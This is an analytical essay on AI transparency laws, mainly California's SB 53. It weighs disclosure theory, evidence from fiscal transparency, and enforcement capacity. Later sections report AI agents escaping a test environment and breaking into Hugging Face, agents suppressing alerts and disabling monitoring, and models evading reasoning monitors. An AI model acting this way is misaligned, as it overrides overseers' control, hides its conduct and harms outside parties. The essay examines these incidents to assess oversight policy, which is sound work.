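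Trade secrets are harder to judge, because the same redaction can protect both the public and the company's profits. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment of its research speed. People who worry about a race between AI companies have some reason to welcome those redactions, and so do Anthropic's shareholders. METR said some of the redactions were hard to describe without giving away the secret. It also said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the missing material was not necessarily damaging.

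AI developers can quickly change what they treat as secret. 机器之心 notes that laboratories had long treated their pretraining loss curves as among their most sensitive information. OpenAI published its curve on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic followed 12 days later, because both wanted to discuss common limits on AI development. This suggests that companies have some choice about what they keep confidential, though it doesn't show that the earlier secrecy was unjustified, since a curve may reveal much less than the methods behind it.

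Under SB 53, the developer decides what to redact, subject to the law's list of permitted reasons. Anthropic also decides what to redact from its voluntary Risk Reports. The company says it will keep redactions to a minimum, and lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as possible reasons. Under the February policy, an outsider had to review a report only if it covered a "highly capable" model and Anthropic judged the redactions significant. The policy's definition of "highly capable" was demanding, and Anthropic said its models at the time did not yet require a review.

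### Why silence doesn't count as bad news

In theory, this secrecy should not help a company with something to hide. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under certain conditions readers should take a company's silence as bad news, which pushes almost every company to disclose.

Suppose three companies, Alpha, Beta and Gamma, have scored 90, 60 and 30 on a safety test. Readers know the three scores but not which company got which. If no company publishes its score, readers expect 60 from each, so Alpha gains by publishing its 90. Readers then know that the other two scored 60 and 30 and expect 45 from each, so Beta gains by publishing its 60. Readers can then work out that Gamma scored 30, even if it publishes nothing. Economists call this process unravelling.

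It depends on several conditions that AI disclosure does not meet:

- **Readers know that the company has a result.** Add three more companies that are just as safe as the first three but never ran the test. Alpha and Beta still gain by publishing. Gamma now stays silent alongside three untested companies, and readers can't tell the four apart. On average, the four would score (30 + 90 + 60 + 30) ÷ 4 = 52.5, so silence makes Gamma look much safer than it is.
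- **Readers can trust what the company publishes.** A summary can be vague without being false, and in California and New York nobody outside the company has to check it.
- **Publishing costs little.** If Alpha's result would reveal a valuable method, Alpha may also stay silent, and its silence will look the same as Gamma's.
- **Readers agree on what a good result is.** Each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, so there is often no common scale on which a missing score would stand out.
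- **Readers notice the silence and act on it.** Many customers will never look for a missing test, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

Leading AI developers averaged only 40 out of 100 for transparency in 2025, which suggests that the consequences of withholding information were too weak to make them disclose more.

A law could correct some of these conditions by giving developers a fixed list of tests and requiring them to state whether they ran each one. Gamma would then have to disclose that it had a result it was not publishing, and readers could draw their own conclusions. The three companies that had not tested would have to say so.

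### Whether disclosure discourages testing

A company that expects a bad result can also avoid running the test, so that it has no result to report or conceal. Government agencies in Chile responded to audits in a similar way. Auctions gave auditors more to check, so the agencies held fewer of them.

SB 53 only partly limits what AI developers can leave out. A developer must run every test it promises in its framework, but it can skip any other test without mentioning it. The law therefore gives a cautious company a reason to promise fewer tests.

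Anthropic has acknowledged that its old Responsible Scaling Policy created a related incentive. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. This acknowledgment does not show that Anthropic ever concealed a result or avoided a test.

Developers also have strong reasons to test. They need to know what a model can do before they can sell or secure it, and they would be embarrassed to learn of a dangerous ability from a customer or a rival. Disclosure is most likely to discourage tests that have little commercial value and could produce alarming results, such as whether a model would sabotage its developer's work. These are also among the tests outsiders most need to know about.

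The compulsory independent testing that California proposed in November would take much of this decision away from companies, which could no longer avoid a bad result by not testing for it. But the state would have to choose the right tests and keep them up to date. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that, because AI changes so quickly, governments can lock in ineffective policies by acting too early and leave the public exposed to serious risks by acting too late.

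## Who uses the disclosures, and what do they need to use them?

Governments have put enormous amounts of budget data online, and people use little of it. When researchers gave citizens information about how officials were performing, behaviour mostly stayed the same. Disclosure has achieved more when an organised group could interpret it and an official body with the power to punish took up what the group found. AI disclosures have only a few skilled readers. Several of the best rely on developers for access, and some will later work for one. California's enforcers can punish developers but have very few AI specialists.

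### Published but little used

Martínez Oriol and Ferreira, writing for the think tank ODI Global, describe a mismatch between the fiscal data governments supply and what people want to know. Governments have often decided what to publish without asking who would read it. They have also built budget websites with little input from the campaigners meant to use them. There is little evidence that even legislators and budget officers, who most obviously need the data, make full use of it. Some countries, including Argentina, Indonesia and the Philippines, have resorted to competitions to get people to work with their budget data.

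After a series of corruption scandals, Brazil required every municipality to publish its spending online in real time, and the country now has about 11,000 transparency websites. But Araujo, who works for a Brazilian state treasury, reports in *Can generative AI make public finance truly accessible?* that barely a third of users can understand what they find there.

Few people will fight for fiscal transparency, because its benefits arrive slowly and are spread across the whole population. Nobody loses much in any one year if a government publishes less. Martínez Oriol and Ferreira report that many campaigners believe international funding for this work is falling, and the United States, long a major donor, has cut its support. AI disclosure may find supporters more easily. In a 2026 survey, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models, though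 people can hold that opinion without ever reading a system card.

*Transparency Is Not Enough* (Lindstedt and Naurin, 2010) argues that disclosure reduces corruption only if the information reaches people who can understand it and those people can punish the officials concerned. The study compared countries and found that transparency went with less corruption mainly where the population was educated, newspapers circulated widely, and elections were free and fair. It also found that information a government released about itself had a weaker association with low corruption than a free press did.

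Both findings are only correlations, but the second still raises doubts about the AI laws, because safety frameworks and transparency reports are information that developers release about themselves.

### Trials in which information did little

Experiments avoid comparing very different countries. In *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?*, Chong, De La O and colleagues (2015) had leaflets delivered to voters before local elections in 12 Mexican municipalities. Some leaflets, delivered in randomly chosen voting precincts, reported how much money auditors found the local government had spent corruptly.

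The leaflets about corruption reduced votes for the incumbent's party, as a supporter of transparency would hope. But they also reduced turnout and votes for the challengers, and fewer people identified with the incumbent's party afterwards. Some voters seem to have decided that politics was hopeless instead of deciding to elect someone else. People who learn of wrongdoing but see no good way to respond may withdraw.

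One trial could be a fluke, and journals tend to favour striking results. Researchers therefore planned seven similar trials in six countries, under the name Metaketa I, and committed in advance to a method for combining the results. Each team was to give voters impartial information about politicians' performance before an election. The Indian team could not complete its trial. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) combines the other six, from Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, and finds no overall effect on whether or how people voted.

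The Brazilian team also asked people about a hypothetical mayor whose accounts the auditors had rejected, and people said they would punish the mayor. But when the team told voters that auditors had rejected their real mayor's accounts, it made no difference to their votes. Voters apparently disapproved of bad accounting but cared more about other things, such as jobs or clinics.

This seems to conflict with the earlier Brazilian research, in which mayors did lose votes because of audit findings, especially where there was local radio. The two results are compatible if it matters how information spreads, because the Metaketa trials tested leaflets much more than broadcasts. A leaflet reaches one household, which may ignore it, while a radio station reaches a whole town at once, so people discuss the story, opposition parties campaign on it, and the mayor has to reply.

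Perhaps people need both information and help organising. The Transparency for Development project tested this in Indonesia and Tanzania. In each country, 100 communities took part and another 100 did not. Local facilitators presented information about care for mothers and newborn babies, then helped volunteers plan their own ways to improve that care. Archon Fung, one of the researchers behind the action cycle, was on the team.

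*Can transparency and accountability programs improve health?* (Arkedis, Creighton and colleagues, 2021) reports that participation was good and that most communities tried at least some of what they had planned. But on average, the project did not significantly change the care women received or how much recent mothers felt they could influence local services. Only a minority of communities achieved a tangible improvement, and few achieved more than one. Villages can complain about some problems, such as a clinic with no midwife, that they have no power to fix themselves.

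These trials mostly studied ordinary citizens, who are not the main readers of a safety framework. The results still count against the hope that public awareness alone will discipline AI developers. Voters can at least vote against a bad mayor, and the Indonesian and Tanzanian villagers were asking for something that would directly help their own families.

### Adding official power

Jonathan Fox's distinction between clear and opaque transparency applies to model cards. In *Social Accountability: What Does the Evidence Really Say?* (2015), he re-examined this kind of evidence and argued that researchers had lumped together two different kinds of project.

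Tactical projects use a single tool, such as a leaflet or a scorecard, and work only on the citizens' side. Their designers assume that people who receive information will act together and that officials will respond. Strategic projects combine several tools, make it safer for people to speak up, and coordinate citizens' pressure with reforms inside government, so that officials are ready to act on complaints. Fox calls this combination "voice" and "teeth". Fox reads the evidence as mixed for tactical projects and more promising for strategic ones.

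The later trials fit this fairly well. The Mexican leaflets and the Metaketa trials were tactical. Transparency for Development helped people act together but did not give them an ally with authority over the clinics.

Fox's argument is better supported on the tactical side, where careful trials have repeatedly found small effects. Researchers can't easily assign a reforming minister at random, as they can leaflets to villages, so most evidence for the strategic approach comes from case studies, which tend to be about successes. Researchers may also be tempted to label a project strategic after it has worked.

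The AI laws contain parts of a strategic approach. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers and lets the attorney general fine a developer that breaks its own framework. The laws lack a dependable connection between outside readers and officials. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, has complained that OpenAI broke SB 53, but the act does not entitle such groups to a reply.

### How a budget group won in Mexico

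The work of Fundar, a research group in Mexico City that specialises in public budgets, shows what it can take to turn a disclosure into a penalty. *Our Money, Our Responsibility* (Ramkumar, 2008), a guide from the International Budget Partnership, describes the case. In late 2002, the chair of a congressional budget committee had 30 million pesos, nearly $3 million, moved from HIV/AIDS programmes to Provida, an anti-abortion organisation that was supposed to spend it on centres to help women.

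Mexico's first freedom-of-information law took effect in June 2003. Fundar and groups working on HIV and women's rights used it to ask the health ministry for Provida's accounts. The groups received thousands of pages, including copies of invoices and cheques, and went through them item by item. They concluded that Provida had misspent about 90% of the money, much of it on publicity and some on luxury pens and clothing.

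The details were easy to understand, and the press covered them widely. Hundreds of other organisations joined the call for an official investigation. Government auditors then examined the accounts and confirmed the main findings. In 2005, more than two years after the transfer, the authorities fined Provida about 13 million pesos, told it to return the original 30 million, and barred its leader from public posts for 15 years.

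Fundar needed several things to get this far:

- **Skills.** Its analysts knew how the budget worked, so they could recognise an irregular transfer and follow the money through the accounts.
- **Money.** Grants from foundations, including the Ford Foundation, paid for permanent staff. Volunteers would have struggled to do the same work in their evenings.
- **Allies.** The HIV and women's groups cared about where the money should have gone, and they gave the campaign a public that an accounting dispute would not have attracted.
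- **A right to the documents.** Provida would not have volunteered its invoices.
- **An official with power.** Fundar could show that the money was misspent, but only the government could impose the fine.

The timing also helped. *Open Budgets* (Khagram, Fung and de Renzio, 2013) compared eight countries, including Mexico, and found that governments tended to open their budgets after political transitions, economic crises, corruption scandals or outside pressure. Mexico voted out its long-ruling party in 2000 and passed the information law two years later.

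The International Budget Partnership supports groups like Fundar and naturally writes about their victories, so the case does not show how often such campaigns succeed. It does show what one success required, even with unusually simple evidence. Anyone can see that money for women's health services should not be spent on a luxury pen. An AI watchdog would have to explain something more technical, such as why a developer's test for biological risk used too few attempts.

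The watchdog would also lack Fundar's most important tool, the public-records request. Under the text of SB 53 published by the legal database Counsel Stack, California's public-records law does not cover incident reports, employees' reports, or summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. Outsiders would be limited to what a developer chose to publish, with no way to request the equivalent of the invoices from the state.

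### Who reads AI disclosures

The readers of AI disclosures differ in what they can understand, what they can do to a developer, and whom they depend on.

| User | Ability to assess the documents | Power over a developer | Possible source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog groups | Often good, but few staff | Publicity; complaints to officials | Donors' interests; their own campaigns |
| Evaluators | High | Publicity | Need for continued access |
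| Academics | High, but slow to publish | Evidence for legislators and courts | Research funding; future jobs |
| Journalists | Varies; often rely on experts | A large audience | Preference for dramatic stories |
| Investors | Can pay for experts | Can sell shares or vote against directors | Gain from fast growth |
| Business customers | Can pay for experts | Can switch supplier | Care mainly about their own losses |
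| State offices | Depends on a few specialists | Fines and, in some states, new rules | Political pressure; the industry's importance to the state |

Investors and business customers have the money to read disclosures closely, but they look mainly for risks to themselves. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions wants to know whether it will leak account details or invent an interest rate, and a system card may help the bank find out. An investor may care more about a catastrophe, because it could ruin the developer, but the investor can lose no more than the shares are worth, however much others are harmed.

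Watchdogs, evaluators and academics are more interested in catastrophic risk, and they have far fewer people. METR's staff of about 35 examines companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The Audacious Project, a group of donors, committed about $17 million to METR in 2024. The Future of Life Institute, which grades developers' safety practices, has been unusually well funded since 2021, when the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin made it a very large donation. Readers of its grades should bear in mind that it also campaigns for much stricter limits on AI.

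Philanthropy lets these groups avoid taking developers' money, but it doesn't remove every tie to developers. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of research on AI risk. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. A shared funder can also make a field look more varied than it is, since groups that check each other's work may all worry about losing the same grants.

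Evaluators' dependence on developers for access may already affect what they say. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who has written bills on AI auditing, has heard evaluators say they must be careful because "we want them to let us back in". She asked what they might be leaving out to keep their access and contracts, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). Many people in the field also see the problem. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators.

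Journalists can reach the widest audience, and a newspaper exposed one of Mozambique's hidden loans. But a reporter who reads that a developer rates its model's risk as low usually has to ask someone else, often an evaluator or an academic, whether to believe the rating. A shortage of independent experts therefore weakens press coverage too.

### People who change sides

Few people can judge a frontier developer's safety claims, and developers want to hire them. The research organisation GovAI reports that people from its programmes took jobs in 2025 at Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places.

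The most detailed guide to implementing SB 53 illustrates this movement well. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published it through the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, in November 2026. Of the 18 people in its writing and advisory groups, one had since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, one to California's Office of Emergency Services, and two to Coefficient Giving. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now at Anthropic, had also helped lead the 2025 report that gave California its "trust but verify" approach.

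The report disclosed these moves, and they had some benefits. A state office can hardly learn to read safety frameworks without hiring someone who has worked on them, and a developer may behave better if it employs people who understand what regulators want. But an expert who hopes to work at a laboratory soon has a reason to soften any criticism of it. Governments face the same problem with bank regulators and defence officials, and often require a waiting period before officials can join a company they oversaw. Such a rule would be harder to apply to think tanks and charities, whose staff have no official duties.

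### Can California's officials assess what they receive?

The Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' confidential reports, is large, but AI is a very small part of its job. It coordinates the state's response to fires, floods and earthquakes. The governor's proposed 2026–27 budget gave it $3 billion and 1,914 positions, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). About $2.4 billion of that was for grants and disaster funding. Its most relevant experience is in cybersecurity, since it oversees the state's centre for sharing information about cyber threats.

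The same document gives a reason not to assume that a big agency will manage a technical job well. The office expected to finish a new emergency call system by 2022. It paused the work in 2024 after reports of lost and misrouted calls, and now expects to finish in 2030. Running a telephone network is very different from assessing an AI model. But the office must now judge other people's reports, and legislative staff noted that its own earlier updates on the project had omitted or understated serious problems.

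In June 2026, the California Council on Science and Technology, a nonprofit that advises the state, placed one AI science adviser at the emergency office and another at the Department of Technology. The adviser at the emergency office is Michael Chen, who used to work at METR and contributed to the Carnegie report (Friedrich, 2026, *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety*). Chen had helped review a developer's report on whether its AI agents might sabotage its work. Chen's job now covers critical safety incidents and the risks of models that developers use internally, which are the subjects of the confidential reports.

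Chen is well qualified to read the disclosures, but one specialist can handle only a limited number. If six large developers each sent a summary every three months, the office would receive 24 a year, or about one every two weeks. It would also receive incident reports, perhaps several at once and some about incidents that put lives at risk. An adviser could read everything and notice a weak argument, but would have little time to reconstruct a company's tests.

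David Evan Harris, of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, has warned that how well SB 53 works will depend on whether the emergency office, the justice department and the technology department are equipped to evaluate what they receive. Nebhnani quotes the warning in *Is this the Ceiling or the Beginning?* and suggests that competent officials would compare developers' risk assessments with independent benchmarks, order more tests where needed, and pass serious failures to enforcers. SB 53 does not clearly give officials the power to order more tests.

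Accounts differ on how much checking the law allows. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say it gives government bodies the power to verify what companies say about their risks. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expects enforcement to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

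ARI's description is more accurate, because the act requires no outside checks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues partly concede this when they say California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. They add that the office must decide early how to sort incident reports by urgency.

Even an expert reader can't investigate an incident without evidence. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. Suppose an AI agent deceives its developer and disables a safeguard. To find out why, an investigator would need the exact version of the model, its instructions, and a log of everything it did. If the developer has already replaced the model and deleted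 the logs, the investigator may have only the short statement in the incident report.

The attorney general's Department of Justice is better placed to bring a case than to discover a violation. The proposed budget included $1.3 billion and 6,093 positions for the department, with a little over half the money for legal services. The committee's document lists 25 legal sections, on subjects from antitrust to cannabis, but none on AI. The department can draw on its consumer protection, corporate fraud and cybercrime lawyers, and it can demand documents once it opens an investigation.

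Cost may discourage an attorney general's department from starting a case. A case that took three lawyers and two engineers a year, at $220,000 each, would cost $1.1 million, which is more than the maximum fine for one violation. Attorneys general do not bring cases to make a profit, and a company might have committed several violations. But a department with many other duties must choose where its lawyers will do the most good, and a small possible fine makes AI cases look less worthwhile.

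California's officials may share incident reports and employees' reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, though they must first strongly consider risks such as exposing trade secrets. They could therefore ask for help from federal specialists who evaluate AI models. Britain has built more of this expertise inside government. In 2023 it gave the team that became the AI Security Institute an initial £100 million, and the institute now tests advanced models itself.

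The two laws on verification organisations and auditors that Newsom signed in September should also make outside help easier to find, because they set standards of expertise and independence, as described in the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). But neither law requires companies to use these organisations or auditors (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans*, 2026).

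The stricter standards that California Governor Gavin Newsom proposed in November would create that demand and require much more of state employees. An official who can order a company to shut down a model in an emergency has to judge quickly whether the danger is real. On December 1, Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the proposals. He also planned an executive order to let agencies start preparing before the bills passed, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026).

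Preparing to use the disclosures will take money as well as orders. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) describes a survey by the association of state technology chiefs, which found that many of the new AI leadership jobs in state governments lack staff, funding and authority. The survey covers state AI officials in general, not the offices that enforce the frontier laws specifically, but those offices will recruit from the same small pool and compete with developers that can pay far more.

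### Letting AI do the reading

AI models can now read a long system card in moments, which removes part of the problem. A watchdog with three employees could have a model compare every version of a company's safety framework and list each promise the company weakened. The model could also check whether each test promised in the framework appears in the system card, or gather everything a developer has published about one risk. People can do all of this, but few have time to do it for every release.

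Older experiments with budget data make the technology look worse than it is. Araujo describes a 2023 pilot in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, in which a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 answered citizens' questions about public spending. It was right 75% of the time. If its errors were independent, someone who asked ten questions would have had only about a 6% chance of getting ten correct answers:

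**0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06**

At 95% accuracy, the chance would rise to about 60%, which is still low for someone accusing an official of theft. Today's models are far better than GPT-3.5, and a careful user can ask for the page behind each answer and check it. Checking ten references takes much less time than reading 120 pages. The pilot was also cheap, with a projected cost of $2,000 a month for 20,000 users, and Araujo notes that newer models are more capable and cost less.

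A watchdog that uses an AI model to read disclosures also has to trust the model. If it asks Claude to criticise Anthropic's system card, it is relying on the company's own product to find the company's mistakes. This is a concern even if nobody designed the model to be lenient, because outsiders would find it hard to tell. The obvious precaution is to put the same questions to models from several developers, including one whose weights the watchdog can run itself, and to look into any disagreement.

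A model cannot find information that a document leaves out. Only 22% of Brazil's state transparency websites have consistent and reliable data, according to Araujo. A better chatbot would still give fluent answers from the other 78%, just as Peixoto's AI tool drew neat charts from incomplete data. In AI disclosure, a model could detect that a developer had dropped a test it used to report, but could not determine whether the developer had stopped running the test or had left out a result it disliked.

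AI tools therefore help most with finding and understanding what developers have published. With them, many more people could spot broken promises and send officials better complaints. Officials could also receive many more complaints, including mistaken ones that a model has made look convincing, and staff in the attorney general's office would still have to decide which to pursue.

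## Have AI disclosure laws had consequences so far?

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and by early December there was no public sign of a penalty under it. A watchdog has used the documents the law requires to accuse OpenAI of breaking it, but the state has not publicly responded. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July, SB 53 did not require a report, and California later sued OpenAI under older laws. New York City's law on hiring software has been in effect longer, but few of the employers that researchers checked had published anything under it.

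### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The group said OpenAI had promised to sort each new model's risks into tiers, but had then released three models without publishing a tier for any of them: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

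The promise is supposed to be in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code. The framework covers four kinds of risk and sets three tiers for each except harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election.

| Risk | How the framework assesses it | What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three tiers | No tier; a "critical" rating under a separate policy |
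| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three tiers | No tier; the separate policy covers chemical and biological risks |
| Harmful manipulation | Method still at an early stage | No tier |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" | No tier; some test results on alignment and monitoring |

The separate policy is OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary. It rates models "critical" if they can carry out advanced cyberattacks by themselves. This resembles the new framework's description of tier 3, so a reader can guess the missing tier for cyberattacks.

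A reader can't do the same for loss of control, because the older policy has no such category. OpenAI did report that models of Astra's class could evade the systems that monitor their reasoning, mainly in tests that instructed them to try. Tier 2 includes this ability, but it also requires that a model evade detection reliably and match a human expert on long, complex tasks. OpenAI published this evidence but didn't say whether Astra had reached tier 2.

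OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit legal requirements.

The framework's wording gives OpenAI some discretion. It says the company uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details of these assessments" when it launches a model. It doesn't explicitly promise to publish the tier, and it doesn't attach particular safeguards to each tier, although Forlini's account suggests that it does. However, it also says that OpenAI reviews the tiers for each risk category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, which would be difficult if the company had not assigned any.

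An investigator would therefore want to know whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately. If it didn't, OpenAI would have to explain why assigning them was inappropriate or impracticable for three releases in a row. If it did, the dispute narrows to whether a system card can leave out the tier and still give "details" of the assessment. The accusation is weakest on manipulation, since OpenAI had said its method was unfinished and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover that harm.

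No outsider can settle this from the published documents. The attorney general could demand the internal ones, and at the end of September the office said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. But the subpoena it announced at the time was part of an investigation into the July hacking incident (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and the office has announced no action over the tiers.

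The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, argues that this rating should have triggered extra safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. Gallagher adds that OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also called its own framework's wording "ambiguous".

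In both disputes, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking rules that OpenAI had written itself, and OpenAI could use the vagueness of those rules in its defence.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models left a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models. Hundreds of AI agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it. The company announced the incident on July 21.

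Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is understandable given the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, since nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars.

The category for models that deceive their developers came closest to covering the incident, but it also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. One could argue that a break-in by hundreds of agents showed such a risk, but the state evidently did not think the incident met every condition.

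So the law, which was meant to give officials early warning, did not require a report of one of the clearest danger signs so far. Requiring reports only after injuries defeats much of the purpose of incident reporting. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because the same fault might cause a crash next time.

A report under SB 53 would have been confidential, though, so the public learned more from OpenAI's voluntary announcement than it would have under the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Voluntary disclosure worked fairly well here, perhaps because Hugging Face already knew about the break-in and OpenAI could not have expected it to stay secret.

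Incidents without an outside victim are easier to keep quiet. The California Attorney General says in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about every incident it knew of. The public learned the figure from the lawsuit. The figure may include many minor incidents, but without the details nobody outside the company can tell how many were serious.

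OpenAI told the Associated Press that since the break-in it had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company had plenty of reasons to do this without SB 53, including an embarrassing failure, an angry victim and the prospect of more incidents.

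### Calls for a stronger law

The incident's clearest legal consequence was pressure to change SB 53. On August 21, OpenAI, which had once opposed the act, asked California to strengthen it. According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major AI lab to ask for changes. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

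OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and Boone notes that California cited this in its lawsuit. If those agents acted only on OpenAI's own systems, the proposed definition would exclude this conduct, even though a model that can switch off its own monitoring is an obvious warning sign.

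Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, instead thinks Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, the stricter bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It didn't require an injury, so it might well have covered the July incident, although OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased.

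The state's November proposals included reporting more kinds of incident. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. This incident did inform policy, but the evidence came from a victim, a voluntary announcement and a state investigation. Officials may also have learned something from SB 53's incident reports, but the public will not see even a summary of them before January 2027.

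### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by testing dangerous models without adequate controls. It wants civil penalties and a court order making OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

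Disclosure matters to this case because OpenAI had repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The state argues that those assurances were misleading. Without them, the state could still argue that OpenAI was careless, but it would have a harder time arguing that the company deceived anyone. Many of the assurances were voluntary, so it is unclear how much the disclosure mandate contributed to the case.

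The case also shows how hard it is to get answers from a company, even with a subpoena. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI responded with publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to. If the state's account is right, officials learned little more about many of the incidents than a member of the public could. They can now ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce more.

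The older laws may also allow stronger remedies than SB 53. A judge can order a company to stop causing a public nuisance, whereas the main penalty under SB 53 is a fine. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a case can involve many violations. If a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, 400 customers would bring the total to $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

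### How much a $1 million fine would hurt

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing covered by Fortune in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The maximum fine would be a tiny fraction of that:

**$1 million ÷ $17 billion ≈ 0.006%**

At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. For someone earning $60,000 a year, the same share of a quarter's income would be about 90 cents. Nobody has proved a violation by Anthropic, and its revenue is included here only to show how large these companies have become.

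If a court found that OpenAI broke the law with each of the three releases the Midas Project named, and imposed the maximum fine each time, the fines would total $3 million. Gallagher thinks the fine does little to deter a company that investors value at $730 billion. The audit studies show that the risk of being caught matters too. A company that expects to escape notice will give even this small fine less weight.

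Fines in the EU could be large enough to matter, since they can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. A company with $68 billion in annual turnover ($17 billion a quarter) could be fined about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

A small fine can still hurt a company if it damages the company's reputation. A bank might hesitate to buy AI models from a developer if a court had found that the developer broke its own safety rules, and investors might ask what else the company had got wrong. But this depends on the state bringing a case and winning it, which has not yet happened under SB 53.

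### What happened to New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in effect longer than any of the frontier AI laws. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check those tools for race and sex bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tools. The law binds employers, including those that bought their software from someone else, so it tests disclosure mandates in general rather than mandates on AI developers.

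Wright, Muenster and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

The 95% of employers without a report did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that a manager's involvement put its tool outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a problem the researchers called "null compliance".

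The reports that employers did publish were suspiciously favourable. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign of discrimination. Almost all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

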